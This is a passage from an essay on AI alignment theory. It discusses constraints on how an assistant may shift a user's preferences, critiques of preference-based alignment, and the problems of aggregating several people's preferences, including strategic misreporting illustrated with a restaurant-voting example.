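Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should limit how an assistant changes people, since they can't prevent it from having any influence. In their model, the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change over time. Two things drive the change: the assistant's actions, and the way the product presents information and choices, which its designers control. The assistant tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

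- **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between her momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not regret the course of events by more than a set amount.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
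- **Epistemic integrity.** Her factual errors about matters that affect her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The constraints have to be used together. In the example, the videos would easily pass the second constraint, because she values them at 9 by the end, so bounded influence has to rule them out. Suppose her tastes would otherwise stay the same, and a designer measures influence by how much a plan changes the value she places on it. The videos change it by 6, the choir by 3 and the guitar by 2. A limit of 4 excludes the videos, and her later preferences then favour the choir. A limit of 2 also excludes the choir, which would have been the best option for her.

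The result depends on the limit, the measure and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave all three open. They admit that a baseline of no intervention suits someone at risk of manipulation but not someone with an addiction, who may want help to change. They report no experiment. The proposal is most useful as a list of things for developers to measure over months, and its advice to apply stricter limits to more influential products is sensible. Developers can't yet use it to judge whether a particular assistant has gone too far.

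### Are preferences the right target?

In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raised a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the idea that a person's values amount to a ranking that a machine could learn and maximise. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, reasons and norms, and reducing them to a number for each outcome loses much of that content.

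Some researchers argue that some values can't be compared on one scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. If the two options were equal to her, an extra £100 of salary would make her choose the job. It usually doesn't, so "equal" is the wrong description, and no single reward function represents her position. An assistant that assumes such a function exists will keep collecting evidence for a ranking she doesn't have.

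Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good travel agent, for example, tells clients when a booking fails, even if they would rather not know.

One reply is that Russell's definition of preferences already covers everything a person might care about, including norms, duties and her father. This answers the objection that preferences are too narrow, but not the objection about comparing outcomes, because the assistance game still needs a number for each one. A designer could instead give the assistant several reward functions and have it defer to the person whenever they rank the options differently. Another reply is that a role leaves out most of what the assistant needs to know. The assistant can't tell from the norms of travel agents whether this client is afraid of flying, so it still has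 to learn her preferences within the limits of the role. The critique therefore seems to make a stronger case for constraining preference learning than for abandoning it.

### One assistant and several people

Disagreement between users is often harmless. Jin and colleagues found that 50% of 5,000 WildChat users tended to want long, informative replies and 36% tended to want short ones. An assistant can give each group what it wants. Problems arise when people must share one result, or when an assistant's work for one person affects somebody who never gets to rate it.

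In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues against a machine that is loyal only to its owner, because it would harm other people whenever doing so benefited its owner. He favours giving everyone's preferences equal weight. He builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that if individuals and the group both choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, the group must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and equal weights require some way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Russell thinks such comparisons are possible to some degree. He also recognises that an impartial household robot might leave its owner without dinner to help strangers in greater need, and that few people would buy one.

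Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a rival answer, in which the assistant follows norms agreed on by the people affected instead of adding up their preferences case by case. Suppose a booking assistant could get its user the last seat on a flight by cancelling a stranger's reservation. If the user would gain 9 and the stranger would lose 7, a simple sum favours cancelling. A norm against interfering with other people's bookings forbids it, and most people would probably accept that norm if they didn't yet know whether they would be the user or the stranger. Russell could reply that the sum should include the damage to everyone's trust in bookings. But that damage would be hard for an assistant to estimate each time, which is a practical reason to have the norm.

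Adding up preferences also gives people a reason to misreport them. Suppose three colleagues tell a shared assistant how much they would enjoy each of two restaurants, and it books the one with the higher total. Any of them could then exaggerate how much they prefer one restaurant to make the assistant more likely to book it.

| | Thai | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 9 | 5 |
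| Total | 17 | 16 |

If everyone is honest, they eat Thai food. But if Ana reports 0 for Thai and 10 for pizza, the totals become 13 for Thai and 20 for pizza, and she gets pizza. She gains 2 and Cara loses 4. If all three exaggerate in the same way, pizza wins by 20 to 10, and adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote. The assistant then can't tell how much each person cares, which is the information it needs most.

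Economists' partial remedy is to charge each person for the loss that her report causes the others. Thai food is worth 13 to Ben and Cara together and pizza is worth 10, so if Ana's false report changed the choice to pizza, she would pay 3 to gain 2. She would do better to tell the truth. But this requires payments, and it gives more influence to people with money to spare. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when people vote by ranking three or more possible outcomes, without payments, every fixed rule either lets one person decide everything or sometimes rewards a false report.

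An assistant that learns by watching people's behaviour instead of asking for reports is harder to lie to, but people who know it is learning from them can still behave in ways meant to mislead it. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect bad feedback, including users who rate replies strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. A system that adds up preferences gives people a reason to exaggerate theirs at every decision. People can also bargain hard over agreed norms, but they bargain over each norm once, usually before they know how it will affect them.
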